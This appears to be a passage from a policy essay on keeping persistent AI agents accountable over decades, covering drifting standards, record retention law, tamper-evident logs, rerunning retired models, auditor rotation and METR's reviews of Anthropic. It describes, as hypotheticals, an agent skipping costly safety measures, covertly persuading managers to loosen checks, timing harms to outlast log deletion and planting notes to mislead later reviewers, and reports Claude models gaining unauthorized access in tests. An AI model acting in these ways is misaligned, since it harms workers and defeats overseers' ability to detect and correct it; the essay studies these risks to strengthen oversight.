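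Public resignations can also increase scrutiny. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. His resignation was only part of the reason, since the chief executives of several AI companies had also called for a slowdown.

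An AI company could measure the loss more directly by counting the unresolved concerns that departing employees hand over, then asking their successors six months later to explain each one. If the successors can explain nine out of ten, high turnover is much less worrying than it looks.

### How an exception becomes the standard

Overseers can become more lenient even if they stay in their jobs and remember everything. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed in the cold, letting hot gas burn through the joint.

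The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the years before the disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA's design allowed no damage to the booster seals, but in 1981 a seal came back from a flight partly eroded. Engineers studied it, concluded a seal could survive more erosion than that, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. But they couldn't prove the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them.

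Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking safety rules to stay on schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the flights were safe. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on schedule pressure and poor communication.

NASA had documented the seal damage flight by flight, so better records would not have solved this problem. The records even made it worse, because NASA took each successful flight with a damaged seal as evidence that damaged seals were safe. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance issue.

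Staff on the London Underground became similarly used to small fires. They called the fire brigade only if one looked likely to get out of control, and managers didn't carry out recommendations made after earlier fires. In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people.

A purchasing agent could produce the same drift without intending to. Suppose it first orders an adhesive that needs slightly more ventilation than the hall has, and nobody falls ill. The next adhesive needs a little more, and the manager compares it with the last one instead of with the safety limit. At NASA the drift ended in an explosion, and the agency redesigned the joint. Lung disease takes years to appear, so the standard can loosen much further before anyone corrects it.

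### Each generation starts from what it finds

The biologist Daniel Pauly described a related kind of drift in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Fisheries scientists tend to treat the number of fish at the start of their careers as normal and measure losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that lower number as normal, so each generation sees a moderate decline and misses the much larger total.

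Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many once-abundant but now depleted species as the youngest. Memory can exaggerate the past, but a difference that large is hard to explain by nostalgia alone.

Vaughan's engineers changed their standard as they gained experience. Pauly's scientists each kept one standard, but older standards were lost as earlier scientists retired. Old records can help with this second problem if newcomers compare the present with the oldest figures and not just the latest ones.

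Automatic monitoring can have the same weakness. Suppose the vapor in the gluing hall rises by 1% a month, and a monitoring program raises an alarm when a reading is 10% above the average of the previous twelve months. The readings never get more than 7% above that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though the vapor is 82% higher after five years. If the program compared each reading with the first one from 2028, the alarm would sound after ten months. A company could therefore keep every reading, lose no staff and still miss the change because of the baseline its program uses.

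### When an old harm gets more expensive

Standards can also tighten, so that people later condemn what their predecessors tolerated. After the Second World War, when heirs of Holocaust victims asked Swiss banks about their relatives' accounts, the banks cited secrecy rules and asked for death certificates. The banks faced little pressure for decades, but in 1998, after lawsuits and a political campaign in the United States, two of the largest agreed to pay $1.25 billion.

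In 1948, an owner who discounted at 5% a year would have valued that payment at only about $109 million, while one who didn't discount would have counted all of it. The banks had outlived most of the victims' immediate families, but they had also lasted long enough to face a generation that judged them more harshly.

Standards have to tighten quickly to offset rapid enforcement decay. In the earlier model, a patient agent facing fast decay expected to lose about 0.5B for a gain of B, because the penalty stayed at 3B. The agent would break even if tightening standards raised the penalty by about 12% a year, which doubles it every six years. For an agent that discounts at 10%, the penalty would have to grow by about 22% a year. Even at 12%, the furniture maker's penalty would reach about $29 million after 20 years, which a small company might be unable to pay.

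Different overseers' standards can also move in opposite directions. DuPont loosened its internal guideline for PFOA in water, while the EPA later set a far stricter limit. This is probably because managers see a practice save money every day without visible trouble, while doctors, courts and the public mostly hear about it once people are ill. If so, an agent whose conduct is visible only to its own managers would mainly face loosening standards, but would also have to meet tightening ones if its harms reached people outside.

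An agent planning a harm would have to guess whether people will later judge it more or less harshly. People have tended to become harsher over time about conduct that caused illness or abused vulnerable people, but nobody can say with confidence how people in 2050 will view a purchasing agent that favored certain suppliers in 2028.

### Could an agent loosen the standards itself?

An agent that talks to its overseers every day might try to change their views. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI moved people's opinions by 10 percentage points or more. An agent could also work its view into ordinary messages without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. In a hypothetical case, this moves an overseer's opinion by only 1 point in eight weeks.

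At that pace, covert persuasion would take about a year and a half to match a single conversation that shifts views by 10 points. It might stall sooner, because overseers could stop noticing the arguments or start to suspect the agent.

How long persuasion lasts makes a large difference over several years. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A single follow-up can't show whether the rest of the effect would fade as well. The table assumes that an agent holds one persuasive conversation a month, that each moves the overseer by 10 points, and that 40% of the effect remains after a month:

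| Conversations so far | Total shift if the effect keeps fading at the same rate | Total shift if the remaining 40% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 16 points | 18 points |
| 6 | 17 points | 30 points |
| 12 | 17 points | 54 points |

In the first case, monthly persuasion soon stops having any further effect. In the second, it could eventually change an overseer's mind completely, although later conversations would probably have less effect than the first ones. The two cases look almost the same after three months, so an experiment would have to last much longer to tell them apart.

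Results from thousands of survey participants also may not apply to a few managers. Most people have heard about political issues from friends, politicians and the news, while a manager may know nothing about an adhesive except what the agent has written. The agent can also bring up the adhesive with every order. Both differences could make persuasion more effective at work. But a manager is responsible for the result and can ask a colleague or a safety engineer, which could make it less effective.

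An agent with only a few overseers also needs to persuade only a few people. If each percentage point means one person in a hundred changes their mind, covert persuasion that moves opinion by 1 point has a 3% chance of changing at least one of three managers' minds. A single conversation with each manager that moves opinion by 10 points has about a 27% chance. But this only helps the agent if the manager then approves the order. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found sizable effects on behavior as well as opinions, but approving a purchase carries more personal risk than most political acts.

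A person or an agent also has to want the standards to loosen. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's positions when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but had no meaningful effect when they only provided information. If this carries over to the workplace, an agent that merely answers questions about adhesives is unlikely to shift its managers' standards through conversation, though its owner could instruct it to, or it could do so as part of its own plan.

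An agent could also argue openly for dropping a safety check, which isn't always misconduct. Human employees often argue that a check wastes money, and sometimes they are right. The agent could send its manager a memo proposing to drop the ventilation check, showing how much it costs and how rarely it finds anything. The memo would show who proposed the change, but a manager who agreed to it would have a reason not to look for the memo later.

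Turnover also limits what the agent can gain by persuasion. If a manager comes round to the agent's view over three years and then leaves, the agent has to begin again with the successor. A change to a written rule would last longer than a change in one manager's mind, and so would anything the agent wrote in the guide that the company gives to new managers. A manager who starts in 2034 and asks the agent how the gluing hall normally runs may be told, truthfully, that the hall has never had fans, and take that as the standard.

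## Which records are kept, for how long, and at what cost?

A manager who starts in 2034 can check the agent's account of the gluing hall only against old records, and the furniture maker deleted the last relevant logs in 2033. Keeping records longer would have helped only if the company had kept the right combination, because some are of little use without others.

### What an investigator would need

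*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to find the cause of a harm: logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. The table adds permissions and the person in charge, and applies the list to the adhesive order of 2028.

| Record | What it could show | What it needs to be useful |
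|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The agent had the ventilation advice when it ordered | The date and the agent's identity |
| Tool calls | The agent bought adhesive but no fans | The agent's permissions |
| Memory contents | The agent had a note to cut costs | A copy from the day of the order |
| Model version and weights | Whether the model would choose the same way again | The complete inputs and memory |
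| Permissions | Whether the agent could have bought fans | The dates on which they applied |
| Responsible person | Who instructed the agent and approved the order | The wording of the instructions |

The model weights depend most on other records to be useful. An investigator who has the weights but not the 2028 inputs can run the model but can't recreate the decision. The inputs are useful even without the weights because they show what information the agent had when it placed the order. If nobody kept a record of the agent's permissions, the missing fan order could mean either that the agent decided against fans or that its account only let it buy materials.

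An agent's memory is difficult to record reliably because the agent can rewrite its own notes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts about how to report attacks on agents, recommends saving in full any memory that the agent can change. It also recommends recording whose identity the agent used for each tool call, and how much freedom the agent had in practice as well as on paper. For example, a manager who approves four hundred orders without reading them appears in the log as the responsible person, although the agent in effect decided alone.

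Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues would keep that text too, but they caution that it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

Different parties usually hold these records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs but can't inspect the model, and the developer has the weights and training data. A regulator who arrives later may have only what the assistant told clients. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points to a similar split between the company that deploys an agent and the companies whose tools it uses. Investigators can reconstruct events fully only until one of these parties deletes its records. If the firm keeps its logs for three years and a toolmaker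 keeps its own for 30 days, investigators have 30 days to collect both.

### What the law requires

According to the amended text of the European Union's AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider must keep automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law sets a different period.

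The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

California law requires developers of the most advanced models who redact a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same rule in New York, where the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These rules cover safety documents, not logs of what an agent did.

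Financial and workplace rules are older, and some require records to be kept longer. The table shows when each minimum period would end for a record created in January 2028.

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period | Ends for a January 2028 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Events in a high-risk system | 6 months | July 2028 |
| US brokers | Business messages | 3 years | January 2031 |
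| US brokers | Ledgers and customer accounts | 6 years | January 2034 |
| EU investment firms | Orders and related messages | 5 years, or 7 if the regulator asks | January 2033 or 2035 |
| California and New York | Full versions of redacted safety documents | 5 years | January 2033 |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Design and testing of a high-risk system | 10 years from market entry | January 2038 |
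| US workplace safety | Workers' exposure to harmful substances | 30 years | January 2058 |

The doctor spots the lung disease in 2037, when only the last two rules would still apply. The technical documentation describes how the developer built and tested the system, so it can't show what the agent ordered. The American workplace rule would help more, because an employer must keep some record of which harmful substance it used, where and when. That record would link the workers to the adhesive, but it wouldn't show who chose the adhesive or whether the agent had the data sheet.

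Most of these rules wouldn't apply to the furniture maker. Purchasing isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the company is neither a broker nor an AI developer. A bank that builds its own lending agent must keep the agent's logs with its other financial records, so those logs could last much longer than the logs of a recruiter's hiring agent.

Six months can also be too short for harms that develop faster than lung disease. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period may end before anyone notices an attack that builds up in small steps. If somebody plants false notes in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on them in August, the January logs may be gone. The EU rules also don't specify how to log tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. They explicitly require logs to name the people who checked a result only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces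 or bodies.

A fixed retention period that starts at market entry is a poor fit for a persistent agent. If the agent runs for twelve years without a major change, the duty to keep its documentation ends while it is still placing orders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the New York law that instead required developers to keep audit reports for the life of the model plus five years. A similar rule for logs could start the retention period when an agent stops running.

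The AI Act requires EU countries to decide how technical documentation will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt, but its article on logs has no such provision. A business that wants a ten-year record of its agent also can't count on the developer's copy and would have to keep its own. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, the company normally kept nothing.

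### How a log can reveal tampering

A company that keeps its own logs can edit them. A tamper-evident log makes this harder by giving each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use complicated formulas, but a toy version shows the idea. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The agent makes three entries in 2028, and the second records that it bought no fans:

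| Entry | Amount | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adhesive | $5,213 | 0 | 7 × 0 + 5,213 = 5,213 | 213 |
| 2. Fans | $0 | 213 | 7 × 213 + 0 = 1,491 | 491 |
| 3. Adhesive | $4,862 | 491 | 7 × 491 + 4,862 = 8,299 | 299 |

Suppose somebody changes the second entry in 2036 to show $1,850 spent on fans. Its fingerprint becomes 341, but the third entry still contains the old one, 491, so the chain is broken. The forger can repair it by recalculating the third entry, which changes the final fingerprint from 299 to 249. The repaired chain would look intact to anyone without an outside copy of the original final fingerprint, but an auditor who wrote down 299 in 2028 would know that somebody had altered the log.

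The toy formula is easy to get around, since adding exactly $1,000 to an entry leaves its fingerprint unchanged. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces fingerprints so long that nobody has found two texts with the same one.

The chain can't show that an entry was true when the agent made it. It would have preserved Vendo's false purchase records. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. If somebody deletes the whole log, the auditor's fingerprint proves that a log existed but can't restore its contents. Comparing the log with a supplier's invoices or a bank's payments could catch some false or missing entries, as long as those businesses still have their records.

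### Can anyone rerun a retired model?

If the logs survive, an investigator could test an explanation of what the old model did by running it again. Suppose the furniture maker's agent had a file stating that the company deleted logs after three years. The investigator could run the same model on its 2028 inputs 50 times, then 50 more times with the file changed to say forty years. If the model skipped the fans in 48 of the first 50 runs but only 6 of the second 50, it probably took the deletion rule into account. If it skipped them about equally often in both sets, that explanation would look much weaker.

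The old model may no longer be available. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines 22 model retirements at three companies and finds a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. Documents kept under the EU's ten-year rule would outlast such a model by more than eight years.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly models under investigation can change or become unavailable. In September 2025, Facchini asked four models how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still ran under the same name, but the extra investment it offered founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000.

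OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, 16 months after the first test. After that, nobody will be able to use any of the four models as Facchini did. A ten-year retention rule would preserve the paperwork until September 2035.

The model name in a log can also be wrong. Since October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, Google disclosed the change in its change log but not in the model's responses, so a company that logged only the name it requested would have the wrong model on record. Facchini recommends attaching a version record to every response. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that outsiders still have no established way to verify which version answered. A company that uses a downloadable model can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping its own copy of the weights and recording their fingerprint.

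Substituting a newer model could give the wrong answer. Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement recommended by Llama's hosting company, on 50 requests that each model had to approve or decline. The decisions differed in 19 cases, though the models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap.

The original model is much more reliable, at least about the decision itself. In Ku and Siddiqui's data, four models each decided the same 50 cases three times. The decision changed between runs in only 4 of the 200 combinations of model and case, but the wording of the reason changed in 64. Some of these wording changes may have been trivial, but a rerun is still better evidence of what a model tends to do than of why it did it. Researchers have methods for examining a model's internal workings, but *FALC* (2026), a research agenda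 for AI forensics, notes that nobody has yet evaluated how well these methods serve as evidence.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The company also plans to interview models before retiring them, but an interview wouldn't reveal what happened in the gluing hall. Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so the adhesive order would be in the agent's logs and memory files, which the commitment doesn't cover.

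Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would cost $120 a year at an assumed $5 per terabyte per month. Keeping the model ready for customers costs far more because it needs expensive chips, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

Preserving a model's weights doesn't guarantee access to the model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users and, on request, to developers. It doesn't promise to do this for every model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. An investigator may also need the old safety filters and settings. In July 2026, Anthropic put a new safety filter on its model Fable 5 without changing the weights, so a rerun with the weights alone might not reproduce what customers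 saw.

The promise also ends if the company shuts down, so the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for somebody else to take over the weights. A court or regulator could require a developer to let investigators use an old model for a few weeks, which would cost much less than keeping it on the market.

### The case for deleting records

An agent's logs can contain almost anything people tell it. A purchasing agent may store a worker's complaint about chest pain, a supplier's private phone number and a manager's angry message about a colleague. The EU's general privacy law lets organizations keep personal data only for as long as they need it for its purpose, and gives people a right to have it erased in many cases. There are exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, but the mere possibility of a lawsuit in 2043 is a weak reason to keep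 everybody's messages until then.

In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down an EU law that required phone and internet companies to store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court objected partly because the law covered people with no connection to any crime. Full agent logs would also include the content of calls and messages, which the law didn't cover.

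Old records are also a target for thieves. In 2023, hackers stole about 7.9 million driver's license numbers from the Australian lender Latitude, and customers had provided only about 40% of them in the previous ten years. Deleting the older records sooner would have protected millions of people. If a company's logs grow at a steady rate, a single breach can expose twenty times as much when the company keeps them for ten years instead of six months.

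Long retention also makes surveillance easier. An employer could search years of conversations to find out who complained about management or asked an agent about pregnancy leave. Stored conversations can even become evidence in disputes that have nothing to do with the people who wrote them. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order has since ended.

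People who expect somebody to read their messages years later may stop writing frankly. Strict logging rules could encourage more companies to hold workshops like DuPont's on what not to write down. Pustozerova and colleagues add that fear of exposing trade secrets can discourage reporting. An attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information.

Anyone named in the logs also has an interest in a fresh start. A manager who approved the adhesive order at 26 may be a careful safety director at 45. If the log is still searchable, her next employer could find that mistake without seeing her thousands of good decisions. Most people in an agent's logs will have done nothing wrong, but long retention exposes all of them to this risk.

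Storage costs depend on scale. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day to its model and each takes up 400 kilobytes. A year of logs is then about 146 gigabytes, which would cost about $9 a year to store at $5 per terabyte a month. A developer with a million such agents would pay about $9 million a year for each year of logs it kept, or $90 million a year once it had ten years' worth. Security, searches and legal review would cost extra.

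These objections are strongest for private conversations and weakest for the agent's own actions. The furniture maker could delete its workers' messages after six months while keeping the order, the data sheet, the agent's permissions and the model version for thirty years. Whether to keep the manager's name is harder to decide. Removing it protects her but could leave nobody to answer for the order. The company could replace her name with a code and store the key separately.

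### Keeping records without exposing them

The company could encrypt the long-term records and divide the key among several parties. For example, the company, a workers' union, an insurer, a regulator and a court could each hold a share, and any three shares would open the records. The organization that coordinates the internet's address system has used a similar arrangement since 2010, requiring at least three of seven outside volunteers to attend when staff use one of its most important keys. This shows that divided control can work for many years, but those volunteers protect a single key and don't have to decide whose private messages to open.

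Legal seals also keep records closed for long periods, unless a government decides to break them. Americans' census answers stay closed for 72 years, and the National Archives opened the 1950 answers on schedule in 2022. But in 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality, and the Census Bureau then gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Deleting records would prevent this kind of disclosure, but encrypting them wouldn't if a new law could compel three keyholders to cooperate.

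A tamper-evident log can allow some deletion. In the three-entry example, the company could erase the text and amount of the second entry but keep its fingerprint, 491, and the third entry would still fit the chain. An investigator could see that the company had erased something, though not what. If an outsider could guess the missing text and check it against the fingerprint, the fingerprint might still count as personal data. The company could prevent such checks by adding a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, then erasing that number with the text.

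Website security shows how well record-keeping by outsiders can work. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and several organizations run public, tamper-evident logs of these certificates. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. After Google found more, Symantec searched again and the total rose above 2,600.

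Google's browser now rejects new certificates that aren't in such a log, which gives companies a strong reason to record them. Suppliers could likewise refuse an AI agent's order unless it came with a receipt from an outside log. That would make unrecorded purchases much harder. The decision not to buy fans would still leave no trace, because it involves no supplier.

A company can also keep records longer where the risk is higher. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even before anyone reports a harm. Radiation records show how useful this can be. The United States compensates former nuclear weapons workers who develop cancer, and investigators estimate each worker's radiation dose from exposure records that go back to the 1940s. If the records are too poor for an estimate, whole groups of workers can qualify without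 one.

But somebody has to recognize the risk in advance. The radiation records exist because employers knew that radiation was dangerous, whereas the adhesive order looked like thousands of others. A rule to keep records for a whole category, such as every purchase of a chemical with a hazard warning, would have covered the order without anyone predicting lung disease.

Better records alone may not deter a patient agent. In the earlier model, enforcement decayed at 0.25 a year, of which fading records contributed 0.10. If the company kept every record intact, the rate would fall to 0.15. The agent's chance of ever being penalized would rise from 18% to 28%, and its expected loss from about 0.5B to 0.85B, still less than its gain of B. If the company also halved the rate at which its overseers lose understanding, the expected loss would reach about 1.2B, enough to deter the agent.

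## How can audits and penalties last as long as the agent?

Intact records deter a patient agent only if somebody can still understand them, and in many companies that job falls to an auditor. An auditor who had worked with the furniture maker for twenty years would remember that the gluing hall had never had fans, but she might also have grown friendly with the managers and used to the agent's explanations. Auditors replaced every few years would be less influenced by that familiarity, but they wouldn't know what their predecessors had worried about.

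### Changing the auditor

Regulators of financial auditing have dealt with this choice the longest. Since 2016 the European Union has normally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member countries can allow twenty if the company invites competing bids. American companies can keep the same firm indefinitely, but the partner who leads the audit must step down after five years.

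Italy made auditor rotation compulsory in 1975, with a limit of nine years per firm. Cameran, Francis and colleagues studied the results in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). In its first year, a new firm worked about 17% more hours than normal but charged 16% less, and it more than recovered the discount later. The outgoing firm charged 7% more than normal in its final year. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later years.

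These figures show what it costs to have an auditor who is new to a company. The law didn't allow the old firm to stay for thirty years, so the figures can't show what would have happened if it had.

Replacing only the lead partner is cheaper than replacing the whole audit firm, because the firm keeps its files. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have checked more carefully because a colleague was about to read the file. But in a large American study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found no decline in audit quality as partners stayed on, and little benefit from bringing in a new one.

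Together, the studies support replacing the individual auditor and keeping the firm. The furniture maker could appoint two reviewers for six years each and replace one every three years, so that one always had at least three years' experience of the agent. But none of these studies covers a client that could learn its auditors' habits as thoroughly as a persistent agent could.

### What METR could see

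Outside review of AI developers is much newer. METR, the research organization that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its access has varied a great deal:

| Review | Subject | Evidence METR had | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Anthropic's report, private documents and material from an earlier review | Very low, but the report didn't establish this |
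| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal report only | Probably low |
| November 2026 | July's models automating research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low, though the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The October review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, was low in July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic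 had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

These findings will stay useful for different lengths of time. A conclusion that relies on the model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model, so the next reviewer has to start again. The finding that monitoring is weak holds until somebody fixes it, and a reviewer who doesn't know about that finding could miss the problem.

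METR has carried evidence from one review to the next. For its May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it reused five passages that Anthropic had redacted from an earlier public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also published two versions of the review, one assessing Anthropic's report as it stood and one allowing for expected corrections. Later readers can therefore see that Anthropic had called a staff survey unanimous although one of the 16 people never directly answered the key question.

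A different evaluator would have trouble continuing METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so a successor would at least know what to ask for. But if the METR staff who saw the evidence leave, much of what the public paid attention to in 2026 will rest on conclusions that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

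The standard can also change between reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold. A reviewer comparing that judgment with a finding from 2028 would need the threshold definition used for each.

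Shared methods would help, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled on a way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that a model has learned to game them.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team much deeper access, which *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as similar to an employee's. The update also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

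Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

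METR's criticisms in May and October suggest that it is still willing to be critical despite those ties. Its dependence on Anthropic's permission is the more serious weakness over decades, since a patient organization could cooperate for years and then withdraw access just before it mattered. Access guaranteed by law would be harder to end.

### Files for the next investigator

American auditing standards require a new auditor to ask the previous one about management's integrity and any disagreements over the accounts. The client has to give permission, but a refusal is a warning sign. A handover file on the furniture maker's agent could similarly record that the hall smelled stronger after the change of adhesive, that nobody had measured the air, and that the company would delete the logs in 2033. The deletion date is the most urgent item, because the next auditor has to investigate before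 the logs are gone.

An open-case register is more useful than a file that someone has to open, because it lists each unresolved concern until someone independent of the operator closes it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, keeps its safety recommendations open in this way and publicly grades the responses. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, it recommended automatic controls that could stop a train when the crew made a mistake. Congress did not require them until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

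The board's memory outlasted several generations of railroad managers, but the board couldn't order them to act. A register for AI agents would need someone with that power, because otherwise the gluing hall could stay listed as an open case for fifty years.

Permanence also matters because an agency's investigators keep their files when the company they investigated closes. In return for companies' cooperation, the NTSB accepts that its conclusions about the cause of an accident can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collected. A permanent body for AI harms could separate conclusions from facts in the same way, so that operators could speak fairly openly and courts would still have the logs.

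### Asking a later model to read old logs

A later AI model may recognize a harm that every earlier auditor missed. In the mathematical model described earlier, an agent that lasts long enough almost never escapes detection if the chance of detection rises every year. Re-examining stored records is the most practical way to keep raising that chance.

Anthropic has already found an old incident by returning to its records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set the scan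 had missed and found the fourth case, which dated from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as serious. The EU requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after six months, the ones from January would have been gone by August.

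The investigators also knew what they were looking for. A scan for web addresses would not find an adhesive order, and someone would have to suspect the adhesive before searching for it. Capable models could broaden the search by comparing every purchase with the safety advice on file at the time. This would require the data sheets as well as the orders, and a person with the authority to act on the findings.

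Even an accurate model would raise many false alarms. Suppose it screens 10 million old orders, of which 50 caused serious harm, and it catches 90% of the harmful orders while wrongly flagging one harmless order in a thousand. It flags 45 harmful orders and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a slower second review catches 90% of those harmful orders and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 40 harmful and 100 harmless orders remain. A few people could check these in a week or two.

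The reviewing model could also be unreliable in ways that are harder to measure. If it was developed from the agent's model, it may miss the same problems or avoid reporting a related model. An agent that expects a later model to read its logs could also write notes to mislead the reviewer. Using reviewers from different developers reduces the risk from related models, and planting known harms in the logs would show how many each reviewer misses.

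Repeated reviews deter patient agents most. Suppose the adhesive order brings a gain of B, and the company reviews its records every five years. Each review has a 20% chance of exposing the order and triggering a penalty of 3B, so the chance of exposure after four reviews is 59%. An agent that doesn't discount expects to lose about 1.8B, more than it would gain, so it leaves the old adhesive in place. An owner who discounts at 10% a year expects to lose only about 0.7B and goes ahead with the order. Deterring the owner requires a penalty whose discounted value doesn't shrink between reviews.

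### Interest, informers and missing evidence

Shapira and Zingales argue that raising penalties to make up for low odds of detection could make matters worse, because a company that faces a bigger penalty also has more reason to suppress what it knows. Their proposals for preventing another case like DuPont's aim mainly to bring information out sooner and reduce the effect of delay.

Prejudgment interest, which accrues on what a wrongdoer owes before the court's judgment, deals directly with delay. In a simplified example, the furniture maker's savings are a single gain of $900,000 in 2028, a court imposes a $2.7 million penalty in 2048, and the owner discounts at 10% a year.

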